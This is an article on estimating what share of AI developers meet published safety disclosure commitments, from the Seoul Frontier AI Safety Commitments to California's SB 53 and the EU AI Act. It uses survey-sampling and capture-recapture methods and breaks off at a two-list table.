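# Estimating the share of AI developers that meet published safety disclosure commitments

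## Disclosure commitments and the share of developers that keep them

A safety disclosure commitment is a public promise or legal duty to publish specified information about the safety of AI systems. This information may be test results, a summary of training data, or a safety framework, which sets out how a company will judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. The compliance share is the number of developers that meet a stated disclosure test on a stated date, divided by the number bound by the promise or law. This share has to be estimated because the developers are hard to list, their documents sit in different places under different names, and some companies ignore requests for information.

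The UK government and the Republic of Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), they promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Each framework must name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and the steps the company will take if a model reaches them. The companies also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets no penalty for a company that publishes nothing.

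Disclosure has been a legal duty in California since 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation. The law binds companies that train the largest models, with heavier duties for those with high revenues. The statute, which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website, review it every year, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, which for large developers includes summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part in them. Violations can bring civil penalties.

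SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI but not Google or Meta, have joined a "Paris call for AI safety and security" and agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models. Each of these commitments applies to a different set of companies, so each has its own compliance share.

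### Why a share as well as a ranking

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. If so, the law works only where companies publish, and the share that do is a basic measure of whether it is working. The legislature found that "not all developers" were reporting consistently and sufficiently, but it did not give the share. That share matters for what a government does next. If 95% of developers publish, a regulator can pursue the few that do not, but if 40% do, the rule may be unclear or unenforced, and letters to individual firms are unlikely to fix that. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing information and public bodies verifying it. This also depends on companies publishing, because public bodies cannot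 verify information that was never disclosed.

Most of the existing evidence comes from scorecards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine companies, with results ranging from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. IBM scored highest with 95, xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14, and the average was about 41. These scorecards are useful to customers comparing suppliers and to companies that want to avoid ranking last. But the researchers chose the companies for their importance, so the scores don't describe other developers. The average score also measures how much the companies disclose, not the share of them that meet their commitments.

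*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports both company scores and a compliance share. Researchers checked sixteen companies against promises made to the US government. The scores, which measure how much of the scoring scheme each company satisfied, ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. On the single test of reporting safety evaluations, five of the sixteen companies received credit. This gives a compliance share of 31%, which needed no estimation because the researchers could check every company in the group.

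Developers are harder to count when a rule applies to more than a short list of signatories. The European Union's AI Act places documentation duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted just over three million model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Many of those will not hold general-purpose models, and one owner can have many repositories. The count is therefore a poor guide to how many developers the Act binds, but it does show how many repositories someone might have to search to find them.

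### Lists, samples and margins of error

Survey statisticians start with a target population, which here is all the developers that the estimate should describe. A developer is in scope if the commitment or law binds it. Researchers work from a list of developers, called the sampling frame, which may leave out some of the population.

The arithmetic here uses an invented list of 400 developers, each with a duty to publish a safety framework, so the resulting figures do not describe real companies.

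Checking 400 developers thoroughly would take a long time, so researchers might audit a random sample, in which every developer on the list has a known probability of selection. If they draw 100 of the 400 with equal probability and find that 60 comply, they would estimate that 60% of the whole list complies.

Another draw of 100 would probably have given a slightly different answer, perhaps 57% or 64%. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one draw to the next. With a sample of $n$ from a list of $N$, and a share $p$ of the sample complying, the usual estimate of it is

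$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{p(1-p)}{n-1}}.$$

The first factor reduces the standard error because the researchers have already checked a quarter of the list. With $n = 100$, $N = 400$ and $p = 0.6$, the standard error is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 52% to 68%. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly drew samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true share for the list.

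A procedure is biased if, over many repetitions, its estimates would on average be too high or too low. Collecting more data does not remove bias. Suppose a language model reads the websites of all 400 developers, wrongly passes 40 that do not comply, and correctly passes every one that does. Its estimate of the share that comply will be ten percentage points too high, even though checking every developer leaves no sampling error.

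*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives the same warning about estimates that rest on predictions alone. It recommends taking the average prediction for everybody and correcting it by the average error in a sample where people have established the right answer. This method is now called prediction-powered inference (PPI), but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces it to survey research of the 1970s. According to *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026), its main advantage is that the corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions do, however, improve precision little, if at all.

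Existing scorecards cover companies that researchers chose, and as of November 2026 no published study appears to have combined them with methods from survey statistics to estimate what share of AI developers meet a disclosure commitment. The nearest attempt is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. On a strict standard, developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). This is a share of document changes, so it cannot be used as an estimate of the share of developers that meet a commitment. The corpus includes all twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, which leaves no unexamined companies to generalise to, so the interval expresses uncertainty about the process that generated the revisions.

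### Five ways for the figure to be wrong

A published compliance share can differ from the true share because it describes the wrong population, the developer list is incomplete, someone missed or misjudged a document, the sample differs from the population by chance (sampling error), or some developers did not respond. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error.

The choice of population can determine the compliance share. Zhu's corpus includes only developers that have published a framework, so the compliance share for publication among its twelve developers would be 100%. This selection is harmless in a study of revisions, but it would mislead a reader who took the twelve to represent AI developers in general. When the commitment is a legal requirement, developers may also dispute whether it covers them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found Hugging Face pages whose owners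 claim that the AI Act does not apply to them because their model is not a general-purpose one. A developer whose claim is correct is excluded from the calculation, while one whose claim is wrong counts as a failure if the required documents are missing.

An incomplete list of developers biases the estimated share when the in-scope developers missing from it behave differently from those on it. This error is called coverage bias. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes a search for the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. The researchers found none from the providers they examined first. They then added names from the European Open Source AI Index and, by 20 January 2026, had four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, Speakleash and Bria AI. All four came from developers missing from the first set,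 so the share based on that set alone would have been zero.

Those summaries also have no fixed location. Under the Act, developers need only publish them "in the same context" as the model, so the researchers had to look through model repositories, legal pages and technical reports. SB 53 similarly allows a developer to include its transparency report in a larger document such as a model card, the standard description that accompanies a model. A search can easily miss a document that exists, and it can also return false matches. When Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for mentions of the AI Act, two coders read all 3,332 matching records and rejected 1,764. Most of the false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for a language called Arosi and appears in garbled text.

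Language models make reading at this scale affordable. The pipeline in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses several of them to score public documentation and can cover hundreds of models. A web label is an inexpensive yes-or-no judgement of this sort, made for every listed developer. How far to trust these labels has to be tested. The experience of Wan and colleagues suggests some caution, because they used AI agents to help find information about companies but still reviewed every item by hand.

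Sampling error is the best understood of the five sources of error. In the hypothetical example, it accounts for the margin of eight percentage points either side of 60%, and a larger sample would shrink it. Auditing all 400 developers would eliminate it but leave the other four errors unchanged.

A developer is unreachable if the audit cannot determine whether it complies, either because it does not answer or because researchers cannot get its documents. Leaving out unreachable developers creates nonresponse bias if silence is correlated with compliance, and the scorecards suggest that it is. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index returned its survey, and they had the five highest scores. They averaged 1.83 out of 4.3, against 1.27 for all nine, so an index of respondents alone would have considerably overstated the industry's average. Part of that gap comes from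 the survey itself, because answering it is one of the 37 indicators and the answers gave the graders more to credit. Wan and colleagues similarly found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six for which the researchers gathered the information.

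## Deciding which developers and which disclosures count

Anyone calculating a compliance share has to make four decisions before collecting data: which developers to include, whether to count each one once or in proportion to its size, what date to judge them on, and what a developer must have published to pass. With $N$ developers in scope, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if developer $i$ passes the test and 0 if it fails, the compliance share is

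$$\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

Any of the four decisions can move this figure by tens of percentage points while every developer goes on behaving exactly as before.

The simplest population is the signatories of a voluntary commitment. Their names are public and they all made the same promise, so a company that has published nothing by the deadline has broken it. But companies that meant to publish anyway had little reason not to sign, so signatories probably look better than the industry as a whole. A population defined by a legal threshold also includes companies that would never have volunteered, although it can be hard to tell who has crossed the threshold. The widest option is every developer that releases a model to the public. It suits someone who wants to know how open the industry is, but many of these developers have promised nothing and may have no legal duty either,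 so the share that publish a safety framework is a disclosure rate rather than a compliance share.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one developer. Google signed the Seoul commitments, but the framework that trackers credit to it comes from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A researcher who matched by name alone could record Google as having no framework and Google DeepMind's framework as belonging to a company that never signed.

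Counting each developer once gives a start-up with a few hundred users the same influence as OpenAI. The alternative is to weight each developer by some measure of its use, $w_i$:

$$\theta_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The two versions can differ widely. Suppose that 240 of the 400 invented developers comply, that ten developers account for 90% of all use, and that the other 390 divide the remaining 10% equally. Counting each developer once gives 60%. The share weighted by use is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 230/390$, or about 96%, if all ten big developers comply, and $0.1 \times 240/390$, or about 6%, if none of them does.

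The weighted figure measures how much of the AI that people use comes from developers that keep their commitments, which is a reasonable thing to measure. But calculating it requires usage data that companies rarely release, and the result depends almost entirely on a handful of firms, which researchers could check one by one. Each company has its own duty to publish, so counting each company once is the natural way to measure compliance.

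### The Seoul signatories

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments show how much the remaining choices matter. The UK government published its page for the commitments on 21 May 2024 and updated it on 7 February 2025 to add new organisations to the original sixteen. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. They joined three days before the start of the summit in France, which was the deadline for publishing a framework.

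METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these were original signatories, and Magic and Nvidia joined later. The compliance share is therefore 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, for the original signatories and 12 out of 20, or 60%, for all signatories.

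The denominator should include the four companies that signed later, because two of them, Magic and Nvidia, are among the twelve that published frameworks. METR's summary mentions the first sixteen companies, the four later ones and the twelve frameworks close together, so a reader could easily divide twelve by sixteen and get 75%. If all twenty signatories published, that method would give a compliance share of 125%.

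A researcher can also reach 75% legitimately, by counting IBM and Samsung as compliant. METR's online tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. If both count, 12 of the original sixteen signatories comply, as do 14 of all twenty. A reader who sees only "75%" cannot tell whether it came from a generous test or an arithmetical mistake.

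The cut-off date also affects the estimate. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three companies. An earlier copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven companies that had published a policy. This copy must date from after 7 February 2025, because it includes the four late joiners. Nvidia is still among the companies without a framework, and xAI's document is labelled "Draft". Eleven is 55% of the twenty signatories, or 50% if a draft doesn't count as fulfilling a promise to publish. METR (2025) had counted twelve by March 2025, so studies with cut-offs in February and March would have produced different figures even if neither contained errors.

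A count of companies that have published by some later date also doesn't show which ones missed the deadline. Nvidia, for example, passes a December 2025 count whether or not it met the February deadline. Researchers interested in punctuality need to record publication dates and report the share of companies that published on time. They also need to decide what was due from companies that joined three days before the deadline, unless they report the original sixteen and the four late joiners separately. Two of the four late joiners had published by the end of 2025.

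No newer count appears to exist. In October 2026, METR's home page still described an analysis of twelve policies, but that is the December 2025 report, which doesn't cover companies that may have published since. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI safety rules that runs to June 2026, still gives the number of signatories as twenty. If no company has withdrawn its framework and no others have signed, the share for late 2026 is at least 60%. It would rise by five percentage points for each of the other eight signatories that has published since the December report.

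All these figures count a company as compliant if it has published any safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter test just after the deadline and found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten, though both had published something. The remaining six companies give a compliance share of 37.5%. The Midas Project also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including these six, and gave none a grade above B-.

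METR's December 2025 report allows other tests, because it records which of nine elements each framework contains. These include capability thresholds, security for model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and conditions for halting development. Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. The companies specifically promised to say when a risk becomes intolerable, and capability thresholds come close to that. Nine of the twelve frameworks have them, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Only six frameworks contain all nine elements.

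| What a signatory must have done to pass | Original sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (METR, December 2025) | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (60%) |
| The same, with credit for IBM's and Samsung's documents | 12 (75%) | 14 (70%) |
| Published a framework with capability thresholds | 8 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
| Published a framework with all nine of METR's elements | 6 (37.5%) | 6 (30%) |
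| Fulfilled every component of the promise (The Midas Project, February 2025) | 6 (37.5%) | not assessed |

The last two rows both count six of the original sixteen companies, but only by coincidence. The two sets of six differ, because Meta's framework has all nine of METR's elements, yet Meta failed The Midas Project's test. METR recorded whether an element was present, while The Midas Project judged whether a company had done what it promised. METR's nine elements are also not a list of what the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a framework that lacks one doesn't necessarily break the commitment.

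When companies must satisfy every item on a list to pass, adding an item can only lower the share that pass or leave it unchanged. That share can never exceed the share that satisfy the least commonly met item. Among METR's nine elements, this is a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which seven of the twelve frameworks contain. Researchers should therefore take the items from the text of the commitment itself and settle the list before reading any company's documents. Otherwise they could get almost any share they want by lengthening or shortening the list.

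An even stricter test would require the company to act on what it published, but for many frameworks outsiders cannot apply it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same twelve companies' documents, found many commitments too vague to determine whether a company had kept them. Meta, for example, promises to restrict access to a dangerous model and protect it against theft as far as is "commercially practicable", and it would be difficult to prove that Meta had not done so. A company that combined the best practices already in use among its peers would still score only 54%, three times the median. Scores like these cannot be used as a share of developers, since xAI has an F from the Future of Life Institute but counts as a publisher in METR's tally.

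### Which developers the laws bind

The signatories of a voluntary commitment are known, but a law usually describes the developers it binds without naming them, so others have to work out who they are. SB 53 describes two groups. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

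Under SB 53, only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, but every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Compliance therefore has to be measured as at least two shares, each with its own denominator. The denominator for transparency reports should also leave out any developer that has released no new or substantially modified frontier model since the law took effect, because it has had nothing to report. Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI. These summaries don't have to be public, so searching company websites can't establish whether a developer has sent them.

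Companies seldom disclose how much computation they use in training. Outsiders have to infer it from clues such as the model's size, the amount of training data or the hardware available, and their estimates can easily fall on the wrong side of the legal threshold. A training run that has just begun also counts, and the public may not know about it. The revenue test is also hard to apply because many AI companies are private and publish no accounts, a small laboratory can qualify as large because of its parent company's revenue, and a company can cross the revenue threshold in either direction from one year to the next.

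Published accounts disagree about whom the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered at roughly five to eight, but also states that no current model reaches the computing threshold. If that were true, the law would bind no one, since high revenue alone does not make a company a frontier developer. A legal analysis of Illinois's law on Mondaq, published after July 2026, reports that a handful of models exceed the threshold and that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. This fits better with METR (2026), whose summary of the legislation names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers the laws govern.

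With so few companies, small disagreements about scope have large effects. If only five large developers had published a framework, the compliance share would be 100% with those five in scope and 62.5% with three more included. Analysts predict growth in the number of qualifying models, which will change the number of developers in scope too, but by less than the model forecasts suggest, because one developer can train several qualifying models. Researchers can at least sort developers into those clearly in scope, those clearly outside it and those they are unsure about, and report the share with and without the uncertain ones.

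New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same scope as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that this is partly because New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. The EU's rules have a broader scope. The table follows METR's summary, and its last row covers only the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

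| Law | Developers bound | What they must publish | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Framework; report with each new model | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a summary of a yearly outside audit | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
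| EU AI Act | Over $10^{25}$ operations, with exceptions in both directions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

In late 2026 no developer yet has to publish a framework under the New York or Illinois law, so the compliance share for either state is undefined and should not be reported as zero. Once the laws apply, they should make developers easier to count. New York's includes a registration programme for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that Illinois will require large developers to file statements of their corporate identity, ownership and contact details from January 2027. If those filings are open to researchers, they will help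 establish which developers are in scope, although a company that ignores its duty to publish may also ignore its duty to register.

The EU's lower threshold brings in more companies, and the European AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Outsiders therefore need to know the AI Office's decisions as well as how much computation each developer used. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A signatory can therefore comply fully without publishing anything. Companies that have declined to sign the Code, such as Meta, can show compliance by other means. For these duties, a share based on public documents would measure openness, and only the AI Office could calculate how many developers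 comply. The AI Act's separate duty to publish a summary of training data is easier to study, because it applies to providers of general-purpose models and the summary must always be public.

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a tally of the frameworks issued under any of these laws, but individual examples exist. Anthropic released a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. METR's count of twelve is not a substitute, because it covers companies that may fall below California's thresholds, and a document written for the Seoul summit may omit subjects that SB 53 requires. Counting only companies that have published an SB 53 framework would guarantee a share of 100%, as Zhu's corpus does. The set of companies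 the law covers may also change, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include it among the choices California still has to make.

### What a high share would leave open

Even if researchers settled all these questions and found that 95% of developers publish what they should, that would not show that the documents are useful, that they are true, or that they have changed how anyone builds AI. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes assuming any of these as a fallacy in disclosure policy. The paper is about training data laws, but most of its argument applies equally well to safety frameworks.

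They call the first problem a specification gap, meaning that a law requires something other than what would serve its purpose. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a general description of their datasets. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal information would need to search the training data, which the law doesn't provide for. Similarly, a safety framework can include a section on biological weapons without naming any test result that would stop a release. The stricter tests in the Seoul table catch some of these cases, but only if the commitment itself asks for the right things.

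A disclosure can also be false. When the US Food and Drug Administration checked random samples of food products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated how much vitamin A or C they contained. A survey that only checked whether products carried a nutrition label would have counted these products as compliant. The responsible agencies still abandoned random checks, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the US had in effect left food labelling to private companies. They expect AI to be harder to police, because querying the finished model can't verify many claims about training, and few government employees have the expertise to investigate them.

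Accurate disclosures may still do little good if nobody acts on them, or if companies respond in ways lawmakers did not intend. After the US began to require labels for sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. AI developers could similarly protect themselves with long documents full of general language. The share of developers that comply might then rise because of better legal drafting, without any improvement in safety.

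There is a reasonable case against estimating the share. Shen and colleagues also argue that enforcing disclosure can draw resources away from more harmful conduct, and a regulator that celebrates a high figure may be tempted to do nothing more. The objection is strongest against a share based only on whether a document exists. It is weaker when researchers also report the share whose documents cover every required item, which can be much lower, as it is among the Seoul signatories (30% compared with 60%).

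Measuring disclosure is still worthwhile because a failure is much more informative than a pass. A published framework is little evidence of how the developer behaves, but a missing one is itself a breach, and outsiders can establish it without access to the company's staff, models or internal records. They can therefore test disclosure across hundreds of developers, which would be infeasible for conduct.

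Publication also has legal consequences under the newer laws. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a vague voluntary promise can become one that a court can examine. Illinois will go further by requiring audits of whether large developers followed their frameworks, though not of whether their models are safe. Shen and colleagues want disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits that can interpret technical documents for everyone else. The compliance share shows what proportion of developers have published anything these groups can use.

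## Listing the developers and estimating how many are missing

The Seoul signatories are already listed, but anyone measuring compliance with SB 53 or the EU AI Act has to compile a list of developers from sources built for other purposes. Each source leaves out particular kinds of developer, and the estimate will omit any developer that appears in none of them.

### Where the names come from

The model database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is an obvious starting point. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. A model qualifies only if reliable documentation shows that it exists and that somebody trained it. Staff aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage since 2018 is best for language and vision models and probably worse for specialised fields such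 as audio generation. Epoch AI also warns that it may be missing more models from China than from elsewhere, because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents. It thinks this gap is small among the largest models.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch AI built an early part of this list. Its researchers looked for every model trained with more than $10^{23}$ computing operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for the most powerful models. They checked leaderboards, queried Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads, and read announcements from the big laboratories. They also searched the web in fifteen languages other than English, checking the top 100 results for several keywords in each. They found many large models they had not known about by searching in Chinese,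 but found none in the academic literature that the other methods had missed. By April 2024 they had confirmed 81 models and found another 86 that might have been large enough, but whose developers had released too little information to tell.

Those 81 models are now old, but they give a rough idea of what a simpler search would miss. Only 38 were available to download, so a search confined to model-hosting sites could not have found the other 43. Hosting sites are better than curated lists for finding small and new developers, because a start-up's model appears there as soon as it is uploaded. But researchers need to filter millions of repositories by number of downloads, and this removes many of those developers.

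Company registers may not include universities or governments, which wholly or partly produced ten of the 81 models. Registers also classify firms by broad industry, so researchers cannot tell from a code for software publishing whether a firm trains models. Registers are more useful for checking names that researchers already have, because they give a firm's legal name and often its registration number and owners.

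Some developers are hard to find by any of these routes. Rahman and colleagues mention security products such as Darktrace and McAfee, whose makers disclose few technical details. They also mention laboratories that train large models without announcing them, but did not know how many such models existed. A company that trains a model only for its own staff may also leave nothing for outsiders to find, but it can be a frontier developer under SB 53.

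Searching for companies that sell AI products would add names to the list, but many would be companies that don't develop their own models. Rahman and colleagues found that the chat and writing services YouChat and rytr used OpenAI's models rather than their own. For other products, including some of Microsoft's and Salesforce's, they could not tell whether the company had trained the underlying model or was using someone else's.

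### Turning names into developers

When researchers combine several sources, the same developer will appear under different names. Epoch AI changes "Berkeley" and "University of California, Berkeley" to "UC Berkeley", but keeps Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations. That makes sense in a database that records who did the research, but a compliance study that did the same would count one company three times. Researchers can avoid this by recording each developer's legal name, registration number and parent company on the date of the study. The date matters because ownership changes, so entries that were correctly combined last year may now belong to separate companies.

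A Polish study of employers gives an idea of how much cleaning combined lists can need. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) combined a public register of job offers with a commercial job site, each with more than half a million records. After cleaning, 83,695 records remained from the register and 135,851 from the site. Most of the reduction came from keeping only advertisements that were open at the end of a quarter, but the researchers also removed 17,166 records from the register and 13,899 from the site because the employers fell outside the study population. The job site did not give employers' tax numbers, so they matched company names against the register, used automated web searches to fill gaps, and checked a selection of the matches by hand. A list of AI developers would be short enough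 to check every match by hand.

The list should record whether each developer is in scope as yes, no or unknown, so readers can tell which entries are uncertain. Many may be unknown, since Epoch AI's documentation gives training compute for only 38% of 3,731 models.

In a list from around mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it estimated had crossed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. It found 22 more that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. When developers had published too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known training compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model with an estimate of $2 \times 10^{25}$ could easily be below the threshold.

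Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5 is a good candidate for "unknown". The company reported using 40% as much computation as GPT-4, which would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the threshold. Epoch AI put it at $10^{25}$ because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported that amount. Both figures are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the law applies.

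Developers are easier to classify than models. The 33 models came from only twelve developers, and one model clearly over the threshold puts its developer in scope, even if the figures for its other models are uncertain. The difficult cases are developers whose largest model is close to the threshold or undocumented.

### Local Law 144 and the unknown denominator

Researchers who studied New York City's Local Law 144 could not determine, for most of the employers on their list, whether the law applied. Since July 2023 the law has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish it. They must also notify applicants that they use such a tool. The law binds employers rather than AI developers, but it creates a similar duty to publish a specified document.

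Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), compiled a list of 511 employers. The list consisted mainly of organisations that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, along with leading providers of internships and employers identified in a pilot study. The researchers drew 391 of these employers at random. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students looked for the documents as a job applicant might, on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They searched for no more than 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked everything the students recorded. They also emailed the employers to ask for corrections, which turned up two audits the students had missed.

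| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only eleven employers posted both documents, but the evidence does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *New Research*, published by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language. If the company weighs the result alongside a couple of equally important factors, it does not have to publish anything. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations,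 and an outsider could not tell from their websites.

Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer may:

- use no such tool
- not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have completed an audit and chosen to withhold it
- notify applicants by email or post instead of on a website
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find

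From outside, an employer that uses no tool, and so has broken no law, looks the same as one that is illegally withholding a required audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can confirm neither compliance nor a breach. A follow-up survey did not settle the question, because 23 of the 26 employers that completed it said the law did not apply to them, and the researchers had no power to check. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

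Some evidence also suggests that employers were withholding audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. One employer had taken down an audit that showed low selection rates for some groups. Publishing such a result can lead to a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than a fine under the city's law.

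The 18 employers with audits make up 4.6% of the 391. If only 39 of the 391 were in scope, including all 18, the compliance share would be about 46%. The figure of 39 is hypothetical, and Wright and colleagues decline to give a compliance percentage because the denominator is "impossible to know". Uncertainty about scope could change the result far more than sampling error, which adds only about one percentage point either side of 4.6% because their sample covered more than three quarters of the list.

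One of the 18 employers published its audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. If it was right, it belongs in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The sampling list also included employers from the pilot study, which had searched for published audits and found 14 from employers. A random draw of 391 of the list's 511 names would include about eleven of those 14 on average, so many of the 18 may be employers that were on the list because they had already published. The true rate among comparable New York employers could be lower than 4.6% for that reason alone.

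California's computing threshold leaves less to a company's judgement than the New York test does, because the amount of computation does not depend on how managers describe their decisions. Outsiders still have to estimate that amount, however.

### Estimating the missing developers from two lists

Even a carefully cleaned list will be incomplete. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many names are missing. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch and see what fraction is marked. If a third of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a third of the population.

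For developers, two lists take the place of the two catches, and appearing on a list counts as being caught. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) traces the use of this two-list method in official statistics to the 1950 United States census, where statisticians used it to estimate coverage errors.

Suppose the hypothetical list of 400 developers came from two sources. After the researchers merge duplicates and remove out-of-scope developers, list A has 310 names and list B has 240, with 150 names on both.

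| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 150 | 160 | 310 |
| Not on list A | 90 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 240 | unknown | unknown |

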